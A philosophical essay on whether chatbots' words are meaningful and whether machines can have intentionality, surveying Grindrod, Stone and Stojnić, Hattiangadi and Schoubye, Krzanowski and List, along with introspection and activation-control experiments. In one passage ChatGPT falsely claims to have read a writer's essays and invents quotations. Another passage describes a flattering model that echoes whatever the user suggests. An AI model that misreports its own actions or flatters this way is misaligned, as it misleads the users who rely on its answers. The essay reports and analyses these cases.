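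Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that it is a mistake to start from theories of mental content. Unlike perception, a speaker can rely on a language that already exists, so meaningful words may require less of whoever produces them. Grindrod adapts Gareth Evans's distinction between the producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal with the person named and can add to what the community knows about him. Consumers rely on that information, as everyone alive today does with Aristotle. On this account, language models can use names, but only as consumers.

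Evans thought that speakers must intend to take part in the practice of using a name, mainly because many people can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later events could settle what a name refers to instead, as in Michaelson's account of "Madagascar". If the user and the chatbot go on to discuss bathwater, that could help make "Napoleon" the aardvark's name in their conversation.

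Grindrod also uses Millikan's theory that words stay in use because they help both speakers and hearers. The function of a declarative sentence, for example, is to give hearers true beliefs. Each new use inherits its function from earlier uses, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. The ant's trail has no such history of use. Grindrod also excludes a simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one, because what words are for doesn't help explain its choices. A large model's training, by contrast, makes it sensitive to the reasons why people use a word. It is hard to see why this difference should decide whether the words have meaning, since even the simple program repeats words that people kept using because they were useful.

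Intentions may still have played a part in the history of language. Grindrod cites Emma Borg's point that speakers' intentions could have created a convention without being needed every time somebody follows it. A chatbot's words might then get their meaning from human intentions rather than from any of its own.

### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise for people as well as machines. Suppose you are in a quiz and want to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but you say "Rats belong to the family Felidae". You have said something false and will lose the point, even though you didn't intend to say "rats". In another of their examples, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child and accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

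Stone and Stojnić use psychologists' models of speech to explain what determines which word someone has used, if not the speaker's intentions. In these models, a concept activates an entry in the speaker's mental dictionary, along with related entries, and the most active entry determines what she says. Someone who wants to say "tennis racket" can therefore say "tennis bat" by mistake. According to Stone and Stojnić, the speaker has used the word whose entry was most active, and that entry's history determines which word it is. For example, "racket" meaning sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, while "racket" meaning noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound.

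Stone and Stojnić think that rules also settle what pronouns refer to. In the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", an unstressed "her" sounds like a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". If pronouns referred to whoever the speaker obviously had in mind, nothing would be wrong with the sentence. They conclude that a convention of English connects "her" with the person in the same grammatical position in the first half of the sentence.

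This is good evidence that intentions don't settle everything about pronouns, but words like "tall" may be different. Stone and Stojnić believe that conventions also govern how speakers settle on a standard for vague words, but they accept that this needs further work, so the Malik example still works for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. However, Hattiangadi and Schoubye make an exception for answers that take their comparison from the user's question, such as an answer to "Is Malik tall for a five-year-old?", and chatbots are usually answering a question.

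Slips of the tongue are a problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. When you said "rats" in the quiz, the thought that led you to speak was about cats, so if that thought determined the word's meaning, you would have said something true. They can reply that an intention only selects among the meanings that convention gives a word, and "rats" can't mean cats. But then "rats" had its ordinary meaning even though you never meant to talk about rats. They could fall back on your intention to speak English, which you still had when you made the slip, but that is much less than an intention to talk about one kind of animal.

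Both sides say almost the same thing about Sita. She has an internal state that distinguishes the two kinds of bat and leads her to say the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye count this as an implicit intention, while Stone and Stojnić call it the selection of a word. Either way, we need to know whether language models have states like this.

### How context changes "bat" inside a model

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's words don't mean anything. A language model first divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a vector to each. The letters "bat" get the same vector in a sentence about caves as in a sentence about baseball. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that no state of the model could make its word "bat" mean the animal rather than the baseball bat, or the reverse.

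This is true only of the first step. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which passes the vectors through many layers. Grindrod explains how a process called attention changes a word's vector according to the text around it. In simplified form,

new vector = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where v₁ to vₙ come from the vectors of the words in the text. The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, and a word gets more weight the better it matches the word whose vector the model is updating.

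Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for how strongly a word goes with animals and one for how strongly it goes with sport. "Bat" starts as (1, 1), "cave" as (2, 0) and "baseball" as (0, 2). If "bat" and one earlier word each get a weight of ½, the vector for "bat" becomes (1.5, 0.5) after "cave" and (0.5, 1.5) after "baseball". In a real model, the vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which are this easy to interpret. In a typical chatbot, only earlier text, including the user's question, can affect a word's vector.

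Training a language model to predict the next word leads it to separate different senses of a word. Stone and Stojnić give the example of "racket", which occurs near "tennis" and "serve" in some texts and near "din" and "banging" in others. A model predicts these neighbours better if its later vectors for the two senses differ, so training pushes those vectors apart.

Most of the evidence that Stone and Stojnić and Grindrod cite comes from BERT, which Google released in 2018. Stone and Stojnić cite two studies, from 2019 and 2021, as strong evidence that language models distinguish fine-grained senses of a word. Grindrod cites a 2019 study that used probes to show that BERT's vectors also carry information about which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. This is relevant to another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses".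 They think that only an intention could determine who was wearing the glasses and whose they were. A model that tracks these links between expressions has at least some internal basis for one interpretation over another.

BERT is small by today's standards and was trained to fill gaps in text, not to write answers. Probes also can't show that a model uses the information they find. But the experiment that swapped Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that states like these can control what a chatbot writes. A chatbot that calls a bat a mammal and then describes how it hunts by echo very probably has some internal state that distinguishes the animal from the baseball bat.

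### What the vectors leave open

The argument from identical vectors therefore fails. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that splitting text into tokens loses information about which units have meaning, because tokens are often meaningless fragments. But people face a similar problem with speech, which has no gaps between most words. "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it", and listeners have to work out where the words begin. Later layers of a model can combine fragments in a similar way.

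They also note that transformers can process proteins or brain scans as well as text, and argue that a transformer can't detect which of these its vectors stand for. But a person can see even though a nerve cell can't detect whether its signals come from an eye or an ear.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine people who speak English*, a language with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If these people produced texts with the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on those texts would have the same parameters as one trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning. But the case is very like Twin Earth, and it shows only that parameters alone can't fix what a model's words mean. Externalists already accept this, and add that the difference in meaning comes from the history of the words.

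The word "and" may not need a connection to the world to have meaning. On one theory, you understand it if you are willing to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". A language model's outputs can follow this pattern. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow it too, if it switches on only when both its inputs are on, and that "and" means *and* only if it connects sentences that already have meaning. This is plausible, but it counts against models only if their other words are meaningless, which the argument was supposed to prove.

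### Does training produce intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that models learn to predict tokens throughout training, so if they intend anything, they intend to predict the next token. This doesn't fit how developers train chatbots. Koch points out that a model that has only learned to predict text might respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Developers therefore teach it to follow instructions, then train it on people's preferences. In this last stage, the model can get a score for a whole answer, with no correct next word to match.

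But getting high scores is not the same as intending to tell someone something. Stone and Stojnić accept the second premise, at least for the intentions that Grice described. Training rewards certain texts in certain conversations, and needn't consistently favour texts that express a particular claim. A flattering model might output "Yes, it's P" when a user suggests P, but "Yes, it's Q" if the user had suggested Q instead. The scores also reflect what earlier raters liked, not what this user believes. Grice's speaker wants to change her audience's beliefs by having them recognise her intention, and this training doesn't clearly require that.

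Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a language model with a speaker, Sita, who gives directions in New York. She remembers that the F train from Roosevelt Avenue stops near New York University, and says so because she wants to help. If she had phrased it differently, she would still have expressed the same belief. A language model generates its words partly at random, and may give contradictory answers to the same question. If it names Canberra as Australia's capital today and Sydney tomorrow, it is hard to find a belief that both answers express. This is a good reason to deny that a settled belief lies behind those answers, but it has less force when a model gives the same answer every time.

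Stone and Stojnić add that an intention usually commits you to an outcome, and they doubt that choosing high-scoring text involves any commitment. The rhyming couplet experiment may be a partial exception, because Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have settled on "rabbit" before it began the line. But it would have committed only to using a word, not to changing what a reader believes.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument works only if both premises refer to the same kind of intention. If they mean Grice's kind, the second premise is plausible, but slips of the tongue count against the first. If they mean only a state that distinguishes the two bats and leads to the word, the first premise is more plausible, but models probably have such states. They could insist that the state must already be *about* bats, as Sita's concept is. Their argument would then depend on whether training can give a model's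 internal states content, and the example of "bat" would add little.

### Meaningful words and the mind behind them

In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. She sent links, and the chatbot praised the essays lavishly. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić point out that we can call these statements false only if they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the statements are false only under the meaning we pretend they have. But Guinzburg wasn't knowingly pretending anything when she asked for help, and the chatbot's words misled her because she took them at face value.

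Stone and Stojnić are probably right that the words were meaningful, but as they stress, that shows very little about what produced them. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, but nobody thinks the photocopier understands it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the photocopy is meaningful, because a copier preserves the meaning of the original text. A chatbot needs a more complicated mechanism because it composes new sentences, but that mechanism isn't necessarily a mind.

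Suppose Guinzburg could have had exactly the same conversation with a team of people typing very fast, with a program that stitched together passages from a library, or with a language model. On Stone and Stojnić's account, the sentences would have the same meaning in all three cases. The people would also have meant something by the sentences, but the stitching program would not have. So the fact that a sentence has meaning doesn't show that its producer had thoughts.

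Stone and Stojnić report that Cappelen and Dever defend a much bolder view in a 2025 book. They treat ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent that knows, believes and wants things, partly because this assumption helps people make such good sense of its answers. But even without the assumption, the conventions of English and the facts about Guinzburg's essays are enough to explain why she could understand the chatbot's sentences and why they were false.

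If a chatbot's words were meaningless, that wouldn't prove it had no mind either. A baby's babbling has no literal meaning, but the baby can be hungry or frightened. To find out whether a chatbot thinks, we have to look at what it can do and what happens inside it. Its account of itself isn't enough, since ChatGPT told Guinzburg that it was reading her essays when it hadn't retrieved them.

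## Whether machine intentionality could be comparable to ours

When you think about an elm, nothing you intend makes your thought about elms instead of beeches. If you can have thoughts without that kind of control, perhaps a machine can too. We can call this the parity argument:

1. Individual intentional control doesn't fix the content of human thoughts.
2. So lacking such control doesn't disqualify a machine from having intentionality.
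3. Selection, learning and social practice fix the content of human thoughts.
4. Machines can have histories that are similar in the relevant ways.
5. So machines could have intentionality comparable to ours.

The first step is too strong, since the regress of intentions shows only that *some* human content doesn't come from intentions. But that is enough for the second step, because if even one thought can have content without its thinker's control, such control isn't required for content.

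If mental content can be fixed without the individual's intentional control, then a machine's lack of such control doesn't rule out intentionality. But it isn't evidence that the machine has intentionality either, just as a dog's inability to fly isn't evidence that it is a bird, even though some birds can't fly.

The third step is controversial. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality think that experience fixes some content, and Haugeland thought that genuine thought requires a determination to get things right. The word "fix" is also ambiguous, since it can mean settling what a thought is about or making it a thought at all. Your history might settle that your thought is about elms and not beeches, while something else, such as consciousness, makes it a thought in the first place. A machine could then have the right history and still think about nothing. The third step supports the conclusion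 only if it means that the right history is enough for thought.

The fourth step is truer of some machines than of others. A robot that learns from the results of its own movements has a history quite like a child's, but a language model's history is less like a child's because its training rewarded it for predicting text or pleasing judges.

### Comparable in what way?

Suppose a mother believes that her son has a fever, and a hospital's AI system has a state that represents the same thing. If his temperature is normal, both are wrong, so the two states have the same kind of content. They may also have the same kind of source, if the mother learned to recognise a fever and training gave the system's state its function. But the mother's belief has a role in her life that has no equivalent in the system. She cancels her trip, sits up all night and is relieved in the morning, while the system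 sounds an alarm.

The parity argument is about where content comes from, so at best it supports the first two similarities. One can also hold without the other. If the system's state gets its content from its deployment function, that state has the same content as the mother's belief but gets it from a different source.

One reason for denying even these similarities is that a machine has nothing at stake. A frog that keeps missing flies starves, but a chatbot isn't harmed when it names Sydney as the capital of Australia. An etiological theorist can reply that a state can be wrong if past successes helped to preserve it, whether or not its errors hurt anyone. Most people outside Australia could also be wrong about its capital all their lives without suffering for it. Still, they care about other things, and they would care about Canberra if they had to fly there. A chatbot may not care about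 anything. If it doesn't, its states play a very different role from ours, but that doesn't show that they have no content.

Another proposed difference is that other people set a machine's purposes. But parents may send their daughter to medical school because they want a doctor in the family, and what she learns there is still about bones and nerves. Dennett makes a similar point with his survival robot. The difference matters more if a machine's states get their content from deployment functions, because a company could then change what those states represent by selling the machine to someone with other plans for it. Parents can't change what their daughter's thoughts are about by changing their plans for her.

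### The hieroglyph copyist

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness wouldn't be enough to make a chatbot mean what it says, though some people suspect it would be. He imagines someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copyist is conscious and draws every sign on purpose, but only someone else, such as an Egyptologist, could understand the result. Krzanowski concludes that even a conscious chatbot with goals might produce words that mean something only to its readers.

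The example does show, as the Chinese room already did, that someone can consciously produce symbols without understanding them. But the copyist has other thoughts. She may think that one sign looks like an owl or that her ink is running out, and she can be wrong about either. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality claim that consciousness is enough to give a creature *some* thoughts, not that it gives meaning to every mark a conscious person makes, and the example leaves open whether they are right.

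Krzanowski says that the copyist has only "procedural" intentionality, meaning that her actions aim at a goal, and that this doesn't require her to represent anything as true. But if she leaves a feather off the owl sign she is copying, she has failed to do what she intended. Her intention therefore has content, even though the sign means nothing to her.

Krzanowski thinks chatbots lack epistemic commitment, which requires having beliefs that can be wrong for the system itself and being able, in principle, to recognise its own mistakes. He allows that this might emerge from a sufficiently complex organisation, but he doesn't find it in current language models, whose training only makes their text more probable. He points out that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would be just as fluent. An externalist would reply, as in the case of English*, that the two models' words have different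 histories.

Chatbots often correct an answer when someone points out an error. The correction alone can't show whether the model recognised a mistake or only produced the kind of text that usually follows a complaint.

### Sampling and commitment

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* also says that language models lack commitment, but its subject is moral responsibility. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed herself to a course of action and has to answer for it. Someone who injures a friend during an epileptic seizure has not. Slightly simplified, the paper argues:

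1. Only an agent that commits itself to its actions can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Language models have neither of these features.
4. So language models can't be morally responsible.

Sampling is the step in which a program picks each word at random, favouring those the model has made more probable. According to the paper, randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an action, even though sampling might look like choosing between alternatives.

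The random step in picking a word doesn't seem to be a choice, just as a die doesn't choose where you go on holiday when you roll it to decide. But another step in the process could still be a choice. Developers can also switch the randomness off, so that the program always takes the most probable word. If a model makes anything like a decision, it does so while computing the probabilities, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did when it settled on "rabbit" before it began a line of verse.

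The paper replies that this computation only follows statistical patterns, even when a model writes out several lines of reasoning and selects one. But a complete description of a system at one level doesn't rule out a true description of it at a higher level. The cells in your brain only follow the laws of chemistry, and we don't conclude that you never deliberate. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) makes this point against the claim that a chatbot is "just" predicting the next word.

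The paper's better evidence is that models contradict themselves. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and then, in another conversation, justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. People contradict themselves too, but others can hold them to what they said last week. A chatbot loses much of what it picks up in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless its developers have given it a memory. This is a good reason not to rely on a chatbot's promises, but it gives little support to the claim that its states aren't about anything. A dog can't make promises either, but its perception of a cat is still about the cat.

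### Agency and belief by degrees

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets less demanding conditions for agency. He thinks that a person, animal or machine has free will if it:

- acts towards goals because of states such as beliefs and desires;
- has more than one course of action open to it;
- controls what it does, in the sense that those states make the difference to its actions.

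Suppose you raise your hand in a committee because you intend to vote yes. Your intention makes the difference if you wouldn't have raised your hand without it, and if you would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of each brain cell doesn't make the difference in this way, because you would have raised your hand even if a few cells had fired differently.

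List thinks we should credit a machine with these abilities only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. A simple chess computer doesn't qualify, since a rule that takes each position to the next explains its moves equally well. Some AI systems may be too complex for any such explanation to be practical. List doesn't think it matters that many of these systems do nothing until someone gives them a task, and he compares them to a hibernating animal, which is still an agent when it wakes up.

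List's conditions can't establish that a machine's states have content, because the first of them already requires beliefs and desires. He treats the success of explanations that mention beliefs as evidence that a machine has them, but that success doesn't explain why the beliefs are about one thing rather than another. He also holds that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. He could therefore agree with *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that today's chatbots aren't to blame for what they write.

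Shevlin compares three ways of thinking about chatbots. One is to regard them as mindless machines and stop talking about their beliefs. Another is to say that they play roles, and to talk about their beliefs as we talk about Hamlet's. The second view fits some of the odder things they write. When Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office, Claude announced that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. But an actor's own beliefs and intentions explain how Hamlet behaves on stage. If a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions of its own, it is hard to explain why its character is so consistent and responds so sensibly to new information.

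Shevlin therefore takes seriously the view that chatbots are minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. Nausea depends on particular bodily mechanisms, so we shouldn't expect to find it in a machine, but belief seems to depend much less on how a creature works inside. If we met intelligent aliens who never felt hunger or pain, we would still have to credit them with beliefs to make sense of what they did.

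Having beliefs may also be a matter of degree. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't fit this into their other views, for example by working out who did it or why. Their conviction resembles an ordinary belief in some respects but not others. Likewise, a chatbot's states could resemble beliefs in that they combine to produce new conclusions, but differ in how long they last and how much they matter to anyone.

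Shevlin sets aside whether these states have content in any demanding sense, so this view doesn't support the third or fourth step of the parity argument. But it suggests we shouldn't expect a yes-or-no answer about whether a machine's states play the same role as ours.

### Can a model control its own states?

People can usually think about aquariums when asked to, even while copying out an unrelated sentence. Researchers have tested whether language models can do anything similar. Anthropic presented one such study in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026) describes the experiments in detail.

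Lindsey told several Claude models to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing out a sentence. He measured how closely their internal activity matched a pattern associated with that word. On average, every model showed a closer match when he told it to think about the word than when he told it not to. Offering a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. Prompts that only mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller difference or none. In Claude Opus 4.1, the pattern had faded by the last layer of the network, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote.

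The results varied considerably from one word and sentence to another. Models were also unreliable at noticing their own states. Lindsey inserted patterns into models' activity and asked whether they detected an injected thought. Even at the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the thought only about 20% of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that open models can notice that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is. Summarizing another follow-up study, Macar writes that models trained only to predict text can't detect inserted patterns, and that the ability emerges in later training.

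In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers identified, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, a pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to write that word later. They asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The pattern for "nine" became active, followed in later layers by the pattern for "seven", although Claude wrote nothing about numbers. When they told Claude not to think about something, the corresponding pattern was weaker than when they told it to, but much stronger than when they never mentioned it. People similarly struggle to keep a white bear out of their thoughts when they try not to think about one. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, notes that the method misses many concepts that take more than one token to express.

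Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, gave Lindsey's task to 25 models with public parameters. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six combined measures, including whether it could adjust a concept's strength on a scale from 1 to 4 and whether it could restrict the concept to one part of the sentence. Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538. Larger models did no better, and the highest score went to the fairly small Llama 3.1 8B. No model could confine a concept to a particular layer of its network. In two model families tested at several stages of training, control improved although nobody had trained the models for it.

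In all these experiments, the instructions named the concept. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, set a harder task. They gave a model a score after every sentence, based on its internal activity, and asked it to raise or lower the score. People who get similar feedback about their brains can learn to control even a single nerve cell. When the models wrote their own sentences, one moved its score by 24 points on a scale where 100 points covers nearly the whole normal range. But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts when it wrote sentences for them. It could therefore have succeeded by learning which sentences raise or lower the score, without any access to its own activity.

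Baldelli and colleagues then gave each model one fixed sentence to repeat for 30 turns, so that it could change its score only by processing the same words differently. Seven of the ten models showed no control. In the other three, scores differed by at most about 2 points between the instructions to raise and lower them. The models were fairly small, so larger ones may do better. For now, models seem much better at following an instruction to think about a named thing than at steering their activity by feedback alone.

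Even a model that could switch any of its states on or off wouldn't control what they were about. When Claude follows an instruction to think about oranges, a pattern associated with oranges becomes active, but Claude didn't create that association and couldn't make the same pattern be about lemons by trying. It could only activate the lemon pattern instead. Someone who decides to think about Paris likewise calls up a thought without controlling what makes it about Paris.

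The experiments therefore don't affect the first two steps of the parity argument. They also can't show whether a pattern is about oranges or about the word "orange", since Anthropic's researchers identify patterns by the words that Claude becomes more likely to write. But they are relevant to the role of a model's states, because a model that can silently work out one number from another is using its states a little more as people use their thoughts.

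### Intentionality and moral status

If a machine's states are about things, we may also wonder whether we owe the machine anything. In *Artificial Moral Patients*, Nye and Yoldas (2021) argue that we can have a duty not to harm something for its own sake only if it has mental states such as experiences, desires or beliefs, and that it can have these only if it has original intentionality.

Nye and Yoldas also think that original intentionality requires flexibility. If Mary believes there is a desk in her room and wants exactly one, she will turn down a friend's offer of another. With other goals, the same belief could lead her to do quite different things. A chess program's states guide only its chess, so they deny that those states are really about pieces or winning. In 2021 they thought AI systems were too specialised to qualify, and named personal assistants as one of the most likely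 exceptions. That judgment is out of date, because a chatbot can now use the same fact in a recipe, a letter or a computer program. But on their view flexibility is only a necessary condition. A machine could be flexible and still have no experiences or desires, so nothing could be good or bad for it.

In *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, Anderson (2012) argues that a machine must matter morally before it can have genuine beliefs. He imagines that John builds an unconscious robot, Robby, to find a medicinal compound on a distant planet. When the compound's price collapses, John moves Robby to another planet, where conditions distort its sensors so that it reports the medicine exactly when there is a valuable solvent underground. John then installs one device that changes "medicine" to "solvent" in whatever Robby says, and another that changes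 it back in whatever Robby hears. Whether Robby is right about the solvent or wrong about the medicine seems to depend on whether the devices are part of Robby, and Anderson sees no principled way to decide that.

He then imagines that someone kidnaps his neighbour Sally and takes her to a planet where her senses mislead her in a similar way. She believes she is growing flowers, which she loves, but she is really mining the solvent. If the kidnapper put two such devices in her brain, it would be outrageous for him to say that he had repaired her and that she now wanted to mine solvent. Anderson concludes that what a creature's thoughts are about, and what counts as part of it, depend on whatever makes it matter morally, such as its capacity for pain and pleasure.

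But Sally's history could explain our judgement just as well. She learned about flowers from real flowers, long before the kidnapping, and the devices don't change that. Robby is like Dennett's coin detector in Panama. If the robot's states got their content from its work on the first planet, it is wrong about the medicine, but if they get their content from John's current use of it, it is right about the solvent. We accept that John's plans can determine what Robby is looking for, but not that a kidnapper's plans can determine what Sally wants. That may be because Sally matters morally, or because the content of her thoughts never depended on anyone's plans for her.
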